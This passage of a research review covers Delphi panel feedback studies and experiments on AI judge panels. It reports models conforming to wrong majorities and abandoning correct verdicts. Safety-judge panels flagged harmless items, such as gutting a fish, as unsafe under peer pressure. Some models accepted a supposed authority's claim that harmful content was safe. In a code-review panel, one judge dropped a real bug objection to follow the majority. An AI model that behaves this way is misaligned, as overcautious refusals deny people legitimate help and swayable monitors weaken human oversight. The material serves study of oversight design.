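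The experiment suggests that better reasons alone may not help much. It tests Bolger and Wright's full proposal less well, because participants had to read the reasons but did not have to evaluate each one or explain why they rejected it.

### What panelists say changed their minds

Another approach is to ask panelists why they changed their scores. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020) did this in three surveys about cancer research, reported in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*. Patients and health professionals rated, from 1 to 9, how important it was for clinical trials to measure each of several dozen outcomes. Before the second round, they saw how the other patients and professionals had scored each outcome, but not their reasons.

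The 967 participants gave 2,298 reasons for changing a score, and the researchers could classify 2,068 of them. The most common reason was time to reflect (482, or 23 percent), followed by thinking about an outcome from somebody else's point of view (424, or 21 percent). In the second group, 291 responses referred to other people's scores, so only about 14 percent of all classified reasons explicitly mentioned the feedback, even though everyone had received it.

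The surveys left different amounts of time between rounds, and the proportion of responses that cited reflection rose with the length of the gap.

| Cancer survey | Weeks between rounds | Cited time to reflect | Cited another person's point of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anal | 4 | 16% | 36% |
| Stomach | 8 | 25% | 15% |
| Prostate | 19 | 38% | 30% |

Fish and colleagues point out that three surveys are too few to establish that longer gaps cause more reflection. The surveys also differed in their questions, their mix of patients and professionals, and how they asked for reasons. In the stomach cancer survey, fewer than a third of the people eligible to give a reason gave one.

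People may also misjudge why they changed their answers. A participant could move toward the majority without noticing its influence and sincerely attribute the change to having had time to reflect. The survey is therefore good evidence that panelists feel reconsidering is important, but it cannot replace a control group that reconsiders without feedback.

Panelists who mentioned other people's scores often cared whose they were. Of the 291 responses that mentioned them, 103 specified patients and only 14 specified health professionals. Doctors and nurses had learned something about what mattered to patients that a single average for the whole panel would have hidden.

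Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, tested how breaking scores down by group affects people. Participants in three similar projects saw either their own group's scores or separate scores from patients and professionals. People changed about the same share of their ratings, and by about the same amount, with either kind of feedback. But patients and professionals agreed more often on which items to keep when they saw both groups' scores (74 to 94 percent across the projects) than when they saw only their own group's (65 to 82 percent). Between 3 and 22 percent of items would have been kept under one kind of feedback but not the other.

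As in Meijering and Tobi's study, the number of changes did not reveal a difference in where people ended up. The effect may depend on how much the groups disagree at the start. *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies* found no evidence that the choice of feedback affected how many outcomes a panel kept, but its panelists already largely agreed in the first round. Neither trial can show which feedback led to better decisions, because there are no known correct answers about what patients and doctors should value.

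### How many reasons a panelist can read

Passing on every panelist's reasons gives readers more work as the panel grows. A median takes no longer to read for a hundred panelists than for ten, but the written reasons take roughly ten times as long. Readers with too much to read may skim, read only some of the reasons or just count votes, and the organizer may not notice.

In *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, Belton, Wright and colleagues looked for signs of overload among the same 252 people who made the ten forecasts for Bolger and colleagues. Participants read 6 to 18 answers per question, each with a reason. They rated the task's demands at a median of 53 out of 100, about typical for computer work, and the rating did not rise with simulated group size. Most said they enjoyed the task, although interest and enjoyment peaked in groups of 13. Belton and colleagues conclude that panels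 of up to 19 people can exchange reasons without overloading or discouraging their members.

They did see a possible sign of hastier reading in the time people took to finish.

| Simulated group size | Average minutes, one reason per side | Average minutes, three reasons per side |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 41 | 49 |
| 10 | 50 | 35 |
| 13 | 45 | 58 |
| 16 | 49 | 50 |
| 19 | 63 | 47 |

People generally took longer as the groups grew when everyone on a side gave a version of the same reason. When each side had three different reasons, people took longest in groups of 13 and less time in larger groups, although there was more to read. Belton and colleagues suggest that readers of varied reasons in the largest groups switched to a quicker method. The evidence is thin, because the fastest readers of all were in groups of 10, where overload is unlikely to explain their speed. But in the largest groups,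 people who read varied reasons rated the task about seven points more demanding than those who read repeated ones.

The times suggest that nobody studied the reasons in depth. In groups of 19 with varied reasons, people spent less than five minutes per question on average. If they had only read, they would have had about 16 seconds for each of the 18 reasons, but they also had to make, explain and revise a forecast. This fits Bolger and Wright's complaint about shallow reading and may help explain why more varied reasons did not lead to better forecasts.

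The limit of 19 applies only to material as simple as this. The reasons were a sentence or two long, and no participant saw more than six different ones per question, because the larger groups just repeated them. Nineteen experts who each wrote a page on a different aspect of a proof would give participants much more to take in. In research on shoppers cited by Belton and colleagues, people choosing among simple products were equally satisfied with 6, 15 or 30 options, but when each product had six features to compare, their satisfaction fell as the number of options rose.

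Belton and colleagues recommend shortening the feedback for larger panels while keeping as much of the argument as possible. Some Delphi software already does this by filtering or organizing the reasons before panelists see them. Even the shortened list can be too long to read carefully, and whoever shortens it has to recognize which reasons are duplicates. On the code panel, a careless summary might combine the crash on empty orders and the complaint about short code under a heading such as "the code seems incomplete," and lose the only detail another reviewer could check.

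## How AI judges revise after seeing votes or arguments

A language model reads the other judges' messages as text in its prompt, so researchers can edit those messages to separate the effect of a vote count from that of an argument. But most of the models they have tested are older or smaller than the strongest models of December 2026, which may revise their verdicts at different rates.

### Following a wrong majority

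*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) adapted Asch's conformity experiment to test 11 language models on 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Each model answered every question alone, and also after reading the same wrong answer from six simulated peers. After reading the wrong answers, GPT-4o missed 24 percent of the questions it had answered correctly alone. The rate was 10 percent for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 95 percent for a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2. Part of each rate may be ordinary inconsistency, because the study did not measure how often models changed their answers when asked again without peers.

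When all six peers gave the right answer, the largest Llama 3.1 corrected its answers to 29 percent of the questions it had missed alone, nearly three times the rate at which wrong peers misled it. A model that starts out wrong often has weaker grounds for its answer, so it has less reason to keep it.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) used seven wrong peers and counted only switches to the peers' exact answer. Twelve open-weight models switched 13.3 percent of the time on average when they had to answer immediately, and 6.7 percent when the prompt told them to reason in writing first. Reasoning also made the models better at the tasks, which probably explains part of the drop. It may have a drawback on a real panel, though, because the paper cites research which found that written reasoning also makes models less willing to accept a correct consensus.

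As in Asch's experiments, scripted peers cannot show how often an exchange helps in practice.

### One first answer, three second rounds

Hao and colleagues used real model answers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, and the researchers had complete records for 1,040 of these, or 5,200 answers. Each copy then answered the contested questions again under three conditions.

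| What each copy saw | Answers changed | Individual accuracy, contested questions | Majority accuracy, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, alone | – | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Its own first answer | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Also the other four answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Also the others' reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

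The copies changed 47 percent of their answers after hearing from their peers, but that figure overstates the peers' influence. More than half of those changes came from copies that also changed their answer on a second look, when they saw nothing from the others.

Hao and colleagues therefore based their strict measure of conformity on only the 3,277 answers that had stayed the same on the second look. In 960 of these cases (29.3 percent), the copy switched to a peer's answer after seeing how the others had voted. Peers clearly influenced GPT-4o, but less than the raw number of flips suggests.

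The baseline rate of changed answers varies greatly between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of its answers on a second look at its own contested questions, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent on its own set. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48 percent when it also saw its peers' answers, so seeing the votes may have made it less likely to switch. The prompt's wording also matters. On a second set of questions, GPT-4o changed 9 percent of its answers when asked to answer again and 17 percent when asked to reconsider.

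### Why the corrections and new errors cancelled

When judges read each other's reasoning, their individual answers were almost four percentage points more accurate than after a second look, but they used 57 percent more tokens. Majority accuracy was exactly the same as after the second look, because reading the reasoning corrected 107 majority verdicts and made 107 others wrong.

Some judges correct their answers on questions the majority already had right, which doesn't change the panel's verdict. Suppose three of five judges are right on each of two questions. On the first question, both dissenters switch to the correct answer. On the second, one of the three correct judges joins the two who are wrong. The panel now has one more correct individual answer overall, but one fewer correct majority verdict.

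Many switches were to wrong answers. The 960 cases of strict conformity consisted of 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 moves from one wrong answer to another. Another 487 answers did not change on the second look or when the copy saw its peers' votes, but changed to a peer's answer when it read the reasoning. Among these, new errors slightly outnumbered corrections, 166 to 146.

Of the wrong answers that remained after a second look, 49 percent came from copies that had no correct peer to follow, and only 11 percent came from copies that faced a correct majority.

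To make a fairer comparison, Hao and colleagues looked only at initially wrong copies that had at least one correct peer, and adjusted for how many peers shared each copy's first answer. After seeing votes alone, these copies switched to the right answer 33 percent of the time, while initially correct copies switched to a wrong one 24 percent of the time. With reasoning, the rates rose to 40 and 32 percent. The arguments made GPT-4o more likely to switch in both directions by about the same amount, so they did not make it better at choosing when to switch.

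The unadjusted rates show how much the outcome depended on how many of a copy's four peers supported it. These rates again cover only first answers that stayed the same on a second look.

| Peers who shared the copy's answer | Right to wrong, votes only | Right to wrong, with reasoning | Wrong to right, votes only | Wrong to right, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 96% | 60% | 76% |
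| 1 | 42% | 61% | 48% | 73% |
| 2 | 22% | 25% | 34% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 19% | 15% |

A copy that was right but had no supporters almost always gave up its answer after reading the others' reasoning. Some of these lone correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since four other copies of the same model got the question wrong. Still, the result is discouraging for an organizer who hopes that a correct minority will keep its answer after an exchange of arguments.

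The last row resembles the code panel, where most judges are wrong and one colleague has the right answer. Copies that were wrong switched to the right answer 19 percent of the time after seeing only the votes. Reading all the reasoning did no better, at 15 percent, perhaps because three of the four arguments supported the answer the copy already had. The reviewer who found the crash might persuade few colleagues if they received all the reports together.

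In a separate test, Hao and colleagues chose 250 cases in which GPT-4o had started out wrong and wrote the four peers' answers themselves, giving no reasons for them. GPT-4o ended up right 6 percent of the time when no peer was correct, 14 percent with one correct peer, 61 percent with two and 89 percent with three. When only one peer was correct, the other three all gave the same wrong answer. GPT-4o could have recognized the right answer once one peer proposed it, but it seldom did unless at least two peers gave that answer.

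Telling copies of a model to switch answers only for a concrete reason did not detectably improve accuracy in a study by Hao and colleagues. The researchers could predict fairly well which copies would adopt a peer's answer, but not which switches would be harmful. They gave the instruction to the 20% of copies most likely to switch. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points, and helpful ones fell by 2.1.

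### The same wrong answer in four forms

Ordinary arguments differ in many ways at once, so Hao and colleagues also held a single peer's wrong answer constant and varied how the peer presented it. The peer gave the answer alone, asserted that it was correct, added empty reasoning that would fit any question (such as that the answer suited the overall context), or gave a plausible but false argument about the question.

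| How the peer presented the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it | Qwen3-Plus adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| Assertion that it is correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| Empty reasoning | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| Specific wrong reasoning | 87% | 37% | 54% |

GPT-4o accepted a peer's wrong answer more often when the peer padded it with text that explained nothing than when the peer simply asserted it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted the padded answer less often, as if the empty text had made it look weaker, and Qwen3-Plus accepted both versions about equally often. All three models accepted the wrong answer most often when the peer gave a false argument about the question itself.

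These rates are far higher than an organizer should expect on ordinary questions. The 500 cases came from 100 questions on which GPT-4o had already shown signs of abandoning a right answer after reading its peers. The prompt also told each model that it had previously given the right answer, but this was true of GPT-4o in only 253 cases. In 193 of the others, GPT-4o had first given the peer's wrong answer, so it may have been returning to its original answer. A broader test used 14,055 answers that had been right at first, with three peers supporting a wrong answer and one supporting the right one. GPT-4o gave up the right answer only 5 percent of the time and Qwen3-Plus 3 percent.

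Some of the effect may also come from having more to read, because the empty reasoning was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, and the specific argument was about 100 tokens longer still. When Hao and colleagues repeated the test with other materials, empty reasoning persuaded GPT-4o only two points more often than a bare answer did. The specific false argument still added another 12 points, so its effect is the more reliable finding.

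### Separating the answer from the reasoning

In Hao and colleagues' experiments, reasons always came with an answer. The October 2026 study *Who Convinced Whom?* tried to measure the effect of each separately. It used three open models with about 8 to 10 billion parameters: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. The researchers gave three copies of a model 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety, then edited the messages between copies that disagreed.

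Influence was measured in logits, the units of log-odds. Each additional logit makes the odds of the reader choosing the peer's answer, rather than keeping its own, about 2.7 times as high.

For Qwen3.5-9B, a message with only the peers' answers moved the reader by 0.59 logits, which multiplies those odds by 1.8. A message with the reasoning but without the final line stating the answer moved it by 1.31 logits, which multiplies them by 3.7. The complete message moved it by 1.95 logits, close to the sum of the two. Reasoning also had the larger effect on Gemma, and on all three models for the questions about values. In Llama, the two separate effects added up to less than the effect of the complete message, as though the answer and the reasoning reinforced each other, while in Gemma they added up to more, as though the two partly overlapped.

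Deleting the last line doesn't hide the verdict, so the 1.31 logits partly reflect the influence of a vote. They also measure movement toward a peer whether or not the peer was right, and 700 of the questions had no agreed right answer.

Another way to separate the two is to change an argument's conclusion and leave the rest mostly intact. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) took messages that reached the right answer, replaced that answer with a wrong one, and edited at most one sentence to match. At least 95 percent of the text stayed the same, so most of the reasoning still pointed to the right answer. Even so, models from two of the three families tested switched from correct answers to the wrong one on two sets of questions. The effect was weaker in the strongest model, Kimi K2.6, and absent on the most structured task. A model that followed the argument closely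 should have noticed that it did not support the conclusion.

But models respond to the content of arguments. *When Debate Helps* (2026) compared the effects of correct and incorrect reasoning of equal length, with the answers removed. For every model and dataset tested, the reader favored the right answer more after correct reasoning than after incorrect reasoning. Because the lengths were equal, the difference can't be explained by longer arguments looking more convincing.

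### Answers that come before the reasons

When a model changes its answer and writes a justification, it may have made the decision before writing the justification. *Who Convinced Whom?* tested this by stopping models right after they had read their peers' messages and forcing them to answer before writing anything.

| Model | Changed answers already present, after reading peers | Changed answers already present, after reconsidering alone |
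|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 49% | 13% |

In about half or more of the cases where a model changed its answer after an exchange, it had already switched before writing any reasoning. Copies that reconsidered alone more often reached the new answer while writing. Models that kept their answer nearly always gave the same answer when the researchers stopped them early, so written reasoning seldom returned a model to its original answer after its peers had persuaded it to switch.

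This seems hard to reconcile with Soffer and colleagues' tests, in which written reasoning halved conformity. Reasoning may protect a model mainly by improving its own answer, and do less to help it examine a peer's. The models in *Who Convinced Whom?* had already written their reasoning in the first round, so they would have had that benefit before their peers' messages arrived.

A model's account of why it changed its answer can be unreliable. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about answers on which they had followed their simulated peers. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2 72B did so in only 7 of 260.

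If the first reading settles so many changes, repeated exchange should quickly make the judges alike, and it did in *Who Convinced Whom?*, where three copies exchanged messages for twelve rounds on a subset of the questions. Among groups that had disagreed at first, 94 to 99 percent were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36 percent of groups whose members had reconsidered alone. After the exchange, the three debaters' verdicts were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, against 1.70 to 2.10 without it.

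Even three rounds made unanimous errors 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than reconsidering alone did. Majority accuracy also rose from the initial vote, by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 points for Llama, though Llama's gain could be due to chance. When copies that had split two to one became unanimous, they chose the original majority's answer 73 to 83 percent of the time.

### Who gave the verdict

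A message can also describe its sender. The log-odds rule gives more weight to judges who are right more often, so a reader should consider a colleague's track record, and consider their job title only as a clue to accuracy. *Who Convinced Whom?* described the peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. It also tested the effect of presenting a peer's text as the reader's own earlier answer.

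| Change to the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person to professor | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Poor to strong record | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| No description to professor with a poor record | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Peer's text to reader's own text | +0.75 | +1.09 | +1.30 |

The figures show, in logits, how far the models moved toward the view in the message. Track record mattered more than status in all three models, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. This order is sensible, but the models knew the record only from the prompt. Whoever writes that description can therefore raise or lower a judge's influence without changing anything the judge wrote.

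The last row shows how strongly a model favors text it takes to be its own. Moving the same text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect, so the preference depended on the text being labeled as the model's own. If a program puts another judge's verdict where a judge's own first answer should go, that judge will probably give it too much weight.

Peers' past answers can also influence a model. In one of Weng and colleagues' tests, six peers answered five earlier questions correctly before giving a wrong answer. GPT-4o then lost 38 percent of its correct answers, compared with 24 percent when the peers had no history. In the reverse test, the peers gave five wrong answers and then a right one, but the largest Llama 3.1 still missed 43 percent of the questions it could answer alone, as if it had learned to reject their answers. Nobody had told the models which earlier answers were correct,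 so they had to judge the peers' reliability themselves.

Even a meaningless label can change a peer's influence. Soffer and colleagues told models that they belonged to Group Blue and that their seven peers, who all gave wrong answers, belonged to either Group Blue or Group Green. The models followed their own group 16.4 percent of the time and the other group 4.2 percent, compared with 13.3 percent when no groups were assigned. They followed peers described as AI assistants 17.4 percent of the time and peers described as humans 11.8 percent. On a panel of humans and AIs, labeling judges as human or AI could give an AI judge's mistakes more influence over other AI judges than a person's mistakes would have.

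A correct ally helped less than one did in Asch's experiments. When the wrong majority and the ally both belonged to the model's own group, the ally made almost no difference. When the ally came from the other group, the model became more likely to choose its own group's wrong answer, with conformity rising to 21.4 percent. Most of these group effects disappeared when the models reasoned in writing first. Weng and colleagues found that the effect of a dissenter also depends on the model. In different tests, a single dissenter sharply reduced conformity in Llama 3 70B but raised it from about 30 to 40 percent in Qwen2 72B.

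Labels that sound relevant to oversight can be just as misleading. When Soffer and colleagues described peers who gave wrong answers as "safety-aligned," conformity rose to 19.6 percent, and when they described the peers as lacking that credential, it fell to 6.2 percent. The peers were wrong in both cases, so the label did not indicate whether their answers were right.

### Votes for "unsafe"

Most of these experiments used exam questions. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, gave six open models a task closer to oversight. The models judged whether items such as prompts, chatbot replies and everyday actions were unsafe. They judged each item alone, then again after reading one-line messages from six simulated peers, who either gave the wrong verdict or abstained.

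Judging alone, the models called 36 percent of the harmless items unsafe. That share rose to 57 percent after the peers abstained and to 88 percent after the peers wrongly said "unsafe." One item asked for the best way to gut a fish. All six models considered it safe at first but changed their verdict after reading the peers' messages.

False alarms rose by 20 percentage points when judges reconsidered harmless items after seeing peers abstain, perhaps because being asked to judge an item again suggests that something is wrong with it. Seeing peers give wrong verdicts added another 31 points, although those messages also differed from the abstentions in wording and length.

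Models accepted a push toward "unsafe" 75 percent of the time but a push toward "safe" only 17 percent of the time. The two figures come from different mixes of models and items, so the exact gap could change. Grant reviewers showed a similar asymmetry, lowering high scores more readily than they raised low ones. A panel with this tendency would soon become useless, though it might look cautious. When their peers were wrong, the majority of the six models flagged every harmless item.

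Hu and Qu also tested one message from a supposed senior authority. When this person called harmful content safe, Qwen2.5-7B gave up its correct verdict 99 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B did so 76 percent of the time, while two of the six models never did. The results show that two judges on the same panel can react to the same message in opposite ways, but they don't show how much of the effect came from seniority, because the test had no matching message from a single peer without a title.

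### Newer models

Newer models are not always more resistant. In a smaller version of the experiment with OpenAI models, Hu and Qu found that GPT-3.5 Turbo changed every correct "safe" verdict after six wrong peers said "unsafe." GPT-4o mini changed 78 to 95 percent of them, depending on the dataset, and GPT-4.1 mini changed 8 to 20 percent. But GPT-5.4 mini, the newest of the four, changed 12 to 58 percent.

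The most recent evidence on vote counts alone is more encouraging. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff asked AI judges to pick the better of two answers, sometimes adding a sentence claiming that between 60 and 90 percent of people preferred the worse one. They called a judge biased if adding the claim clearly changed at least 5 more verdicts per 100 than sending the same prompt twice did.

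By that standard, a claimed majority did not bias any of the five language models from 2026 (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B). Attributing the worse answer to a famous model did not bias them either, though the prompt had told the judges to ignore the assistants' names.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. The claimed majority biased five of them. Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27. Writing a short explanation before the verdict may have protected the ordinary language models, as written reasoning did in Soffer and colleagues' tests. But the decision models also differed in training and request format, so the cause is uncertain.

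A model's resistance in this test doesn't show an organizer how it would use the recorded verdicts of six colleagues who examined the same code. A good judge should give those verdicts some weight, but it may be right to ignore a sentence about what unnamed people prefer, which is poorer evidence.

It also doesn't show how a model would respond to an argument. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) describes a test of 14 models that judge images together with text. When wrong answers came with plausible explanations, 12 of the 14 became more inclined to accept answers. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna.

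## What exchange does to the panel's accuracy and disagreement

Hao and colleagues found that reading reasons improved individual judges' accuracy more than a second look did, but did not do the same for the majority verdict. An organizer needs to know whether an exchange makes the majority right more often and whether the votes still show which verdicts are doubtful.

### Six correct balls and four wrong ones

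Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue mathematically that debate leaves a judge's expected accuracy unchanged. Their model works like an urn. Suppose a judge's urn holds six balls for the correct verdict and four for the wrong one. The judge votes by drawing a ball at random, so it is right 60 percent of the time, and then returns the ball with another of the same kind. After a correct draw, seven of the eleven balls are correct. After a wrong draw, six of the eleven are. The expected share of correct balls is

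0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6,

which is where it started. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value.

In the model of debate, every judge has an urn and adds one ball for each verdict it sees, including its own. If all the judges start with the same urn and see all the verdicts, an average of 60 percent of the balls they add will represent correct verdicts. So each judge's expected accuracy stays at 60 percent, however many rounds the debate lasts.

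Any single debate can still go well or badly, because the first few draws strongly affect the urn's final mix. If someone keeps drawing from one urn and adding balls, correct balls end up in the majority about 75 percent of the time. If 101 judges instead vote without any exchange, each drawing once from their own unchanged urn, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. That figure requires independent errors, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that its ten AI judges were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones before any exchange. In the model, an exchange reduces independence further because every urn receives the same new balls.

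The model treats messages only as votes. A judge counts how many others gave each answer and adds that many balls for it, so "it crashes on an empty order" has the same effect as "the code looks too short." Choi and colleagues suggest that a measure of similarity between longer responses could replace the count, but their proof does not give better arguments more weight. The proof covers only the case where the number of votes is all that matters, so it cannot show that arguments are useless.

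Sharing arguments improves a panel only if arguments for correct verdicts persuade more than arguments for wrong ones. Suppose now that a correct verdict has the better argument and adds two balls, while a wrong one still adds one. The expected share of correct balls then rises from 60 to about 62 percent after one draw. If wrong verdicts have the more persuasive arguments and add two balls, while correct ones add one, the share falls to about 58 percent.

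Two later papers try to create that advantage. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained models to state confidence that matched their accuracy and to take one another's confidence into account. They also started debates with more varied answers, so that a correct one was more likely to be among them. Their methods beat majority voting on six sets of reasoning questions. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each model's private critique of the discussion to the urn model, and shows that expected accuracy rises if training makes this critique favor the truth. Asking models without such training how confident they are may not bring the same benefit, since models often report high confidence in wrong answers.

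Hu and colleagues' theorem that debate beats voting rests on nearly the opposite assumption. In their model, a response is evidence about the right way to understand the task, so one good response raises everyone's expected accuracy. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) calls the two theories complementary. Because their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions about messages, experiments are needed to determine which theory describes a given panel.

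The urn argument also changes when judges differ in accuracy. Suppose two judges have ten balls each, but one has nine correct and the other has five. After they exchange verdicts, the stronger judge's expected accuracy falls from 90 to about 87 percent, and the weaker judge's rises from 50 to about 53 percent. A study that followed only the weaker judge would report that exchange helps, even though the two judges' average stays at 70 percent.

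### Debate against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues tested their theory on seven sets of questions. Unlike the judges in the theory, the models in the experiments read one another's full responses, including the reasoning. The table compares a majority vote among five copies of a small model with a vote among five copies after two rounds of debate.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B, vote | Qwen2.5-7B, debate | Llama-3.1-8B, vote | Llama-3.1-8B, debate |
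|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| School mathematics | 94.0% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 79.3% |
| Professional medicine | 79.4% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 78.7% |
| Formal logic | 54.0% | 55.6% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 80.3% | 80.3% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| Common sense | 83.0% | 85.7% | 78.0% | 72.7% |
| Choosing the more helpful or harmless text | 48.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
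| Average | 76.9% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 69.3% |

Voting was more accurate on average for both models, but for Qwen that lead came from the two mathematical tasks. On the other five, debate was slightly more accurate on four and tied with voting on one. On the last task, which most resembles overseeing AI, both methods scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The table is good evidence that debate does not reliably beat voting, but weak evidence about panels of judges.

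The theory predicts that the average accuracy of individual copies will not change, and it mostly stayed level over five rounds. One exception was Qwen on formal logic, where average accuracy fell from 49 to 40 percent. Arithmetic showed a larger discrepancy. A single copy of Qwen working alone was right 81 percent of the time, but the five debaters averaged 54 percent in the first round. The urn model predicts no such gap, so something besides vote counting must have lowered the debaters' accuracy.

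Choi and colleagues then changed the debate to favor correct answers. In one version, a program with access to the answer key stopped any copy that had given the right answer from changing it. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose to 83 percent, compared with 77 percent for voting. This shows how much a panel could gain if its members kept their correct answers, but the method only works on questions whose answers are already known.

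Two other versions used the majority answer in place of the key. In one, copies that agreed with the previous round's majority kept their answers. In the other, each copy had a 30 percent chance of adopting the majority answer. Both raised Qwen's average after two rounds from about 73 to 76 percent, still slightly below a vote with no debate. They worked mainly by making the debate more like that vote.

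Small details of scoring can reverse comparisons between debate and voting. With an earlier study's method of extracting answers from text, debate beat voting on school mathematics by 75 to 67 percent. When Choi and colleagues told the models to put their answers in a standard format, voting won by 94 to 89 percent. Some gains that earlier studies credited to debate may therefore have come from answers that were easier for a program to read.

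### Debate against a second look

Debaters also get more time to think than voters do, so *The Cost of Consensus* compared debate with two controls, in which models either reconsidered their answers or read unrelated reasoning. Ten copies of a model answered each question, then revised their answers twice.

| Model and questions | Peers' reasoning | Unrelated reasoning | Nothing from others |
|---|---|---|---|
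| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science and logic | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, science and logic | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science and logic | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate did worse than isolated revision in every row, although Llama's differences could be due to chance. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens and, in most cases, made the panels more uniform. On science and logic, 90 percent of Qwen's copies gave the most common answer after debate, compared with 82 percent after isolated revision. At least one copy of Qwen gave the right answer to 74 percent of those questions, but the debating panel chose the right answer only 61 percent of the time.

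Ministral's collapse in mathematics may simply be due to a length limit. Each copy could write at most 350 tokens, and its responses after debate averaged about 338, so many were probably cut off before the final answer. The other rows are more trustworthy, though peers' reasoning was also short, at no more than 140 tokens each.

Hu and colleagues found that debate usually did better than a majority vote when seven copies of a model judged other AI systems' answers. They tested four text models and three that also read images, with debates of up to ten rounds. Debate did better in 15 of 22 comparisons, worse in six and equally well in one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model in the study, improved with debate on all six sets of tasks. Its largest gain was in judging how well answers follow instructions, where its accuracy rose from 77.8 percent with voting to 81.8 percent with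 debate. But debate lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 81.8 to 74.0 percent on a set of reasoning tasks.

These results suggest that debate can sometimes help judges, and that stronger models may gain more from it. But the study had no group that took a second look without debating, so it can't show that the judges learned from one another. Most of Gemini's gains were between 1 and 2.5 points, and in Hao and colleagues' experiment a second look alone raised majority accuracy by about 1 point.

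Reconsidering alone does not always help either. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Llama's panels became less accurate when they did so, which partly explains why debate clearly worked better for them. For Qwen and Gemma, the study did not establish which method was better.

The judges in Hu and colleagues' panels also mostly stopped disagreeing. Before the debate, the number of correct judges varied widely from item to item. After two rounds, usually either all seven were right or all seven were wrong. Majority accuracy can rise in such a panel while its mistakes become harder to notice, because judges rarely dissent.

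### Seven judges and 600 programs

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured this loss on a task much like the code example. Seven models from different providers, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, judged whether 600 short programs written by seven other models were correct. Shu ran a full set of tests on each program to find the right verdict, but the judges never saw the results.

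The judges first voted independently. In each of the next three rounds, each judge saw the other six judges' latest verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, without names and in random order. Shu permanently dropped a program if any judge's response lacked a readable verdict. The table covers the 291 programs that remained through every round.

| | Blind round | First exchange | Second exchange | Third exchange |
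|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous panels | 39.5% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Majority correct | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Four-to-three votes | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Judges who changed their verdict | – | 11.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Almost all the disagreement disappeared in the first exchange, while accuracy barely changed. The panel corrected two of its 24 errors and made no new ones. In the blind round, at least one judge had dissented on 16 of the 24 errors. By the last round, all 22 remaining errors were unanimous.

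On the slightly larger set of programs that survived the first exchange, 96 percent of judges' flips were to the verdict held by most of their peers. One judge that had found a real bug dropped its objection without answering it, writing, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

The 96 percent could reflect judges copying the majority or correcting their own mistakes. Because most of the programs were correct and most judges had said so, a judge that reread the code and noticed its mistake would usually join the majority too. Shu ran several controls to separate these explanations.

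### Where the agreement came from

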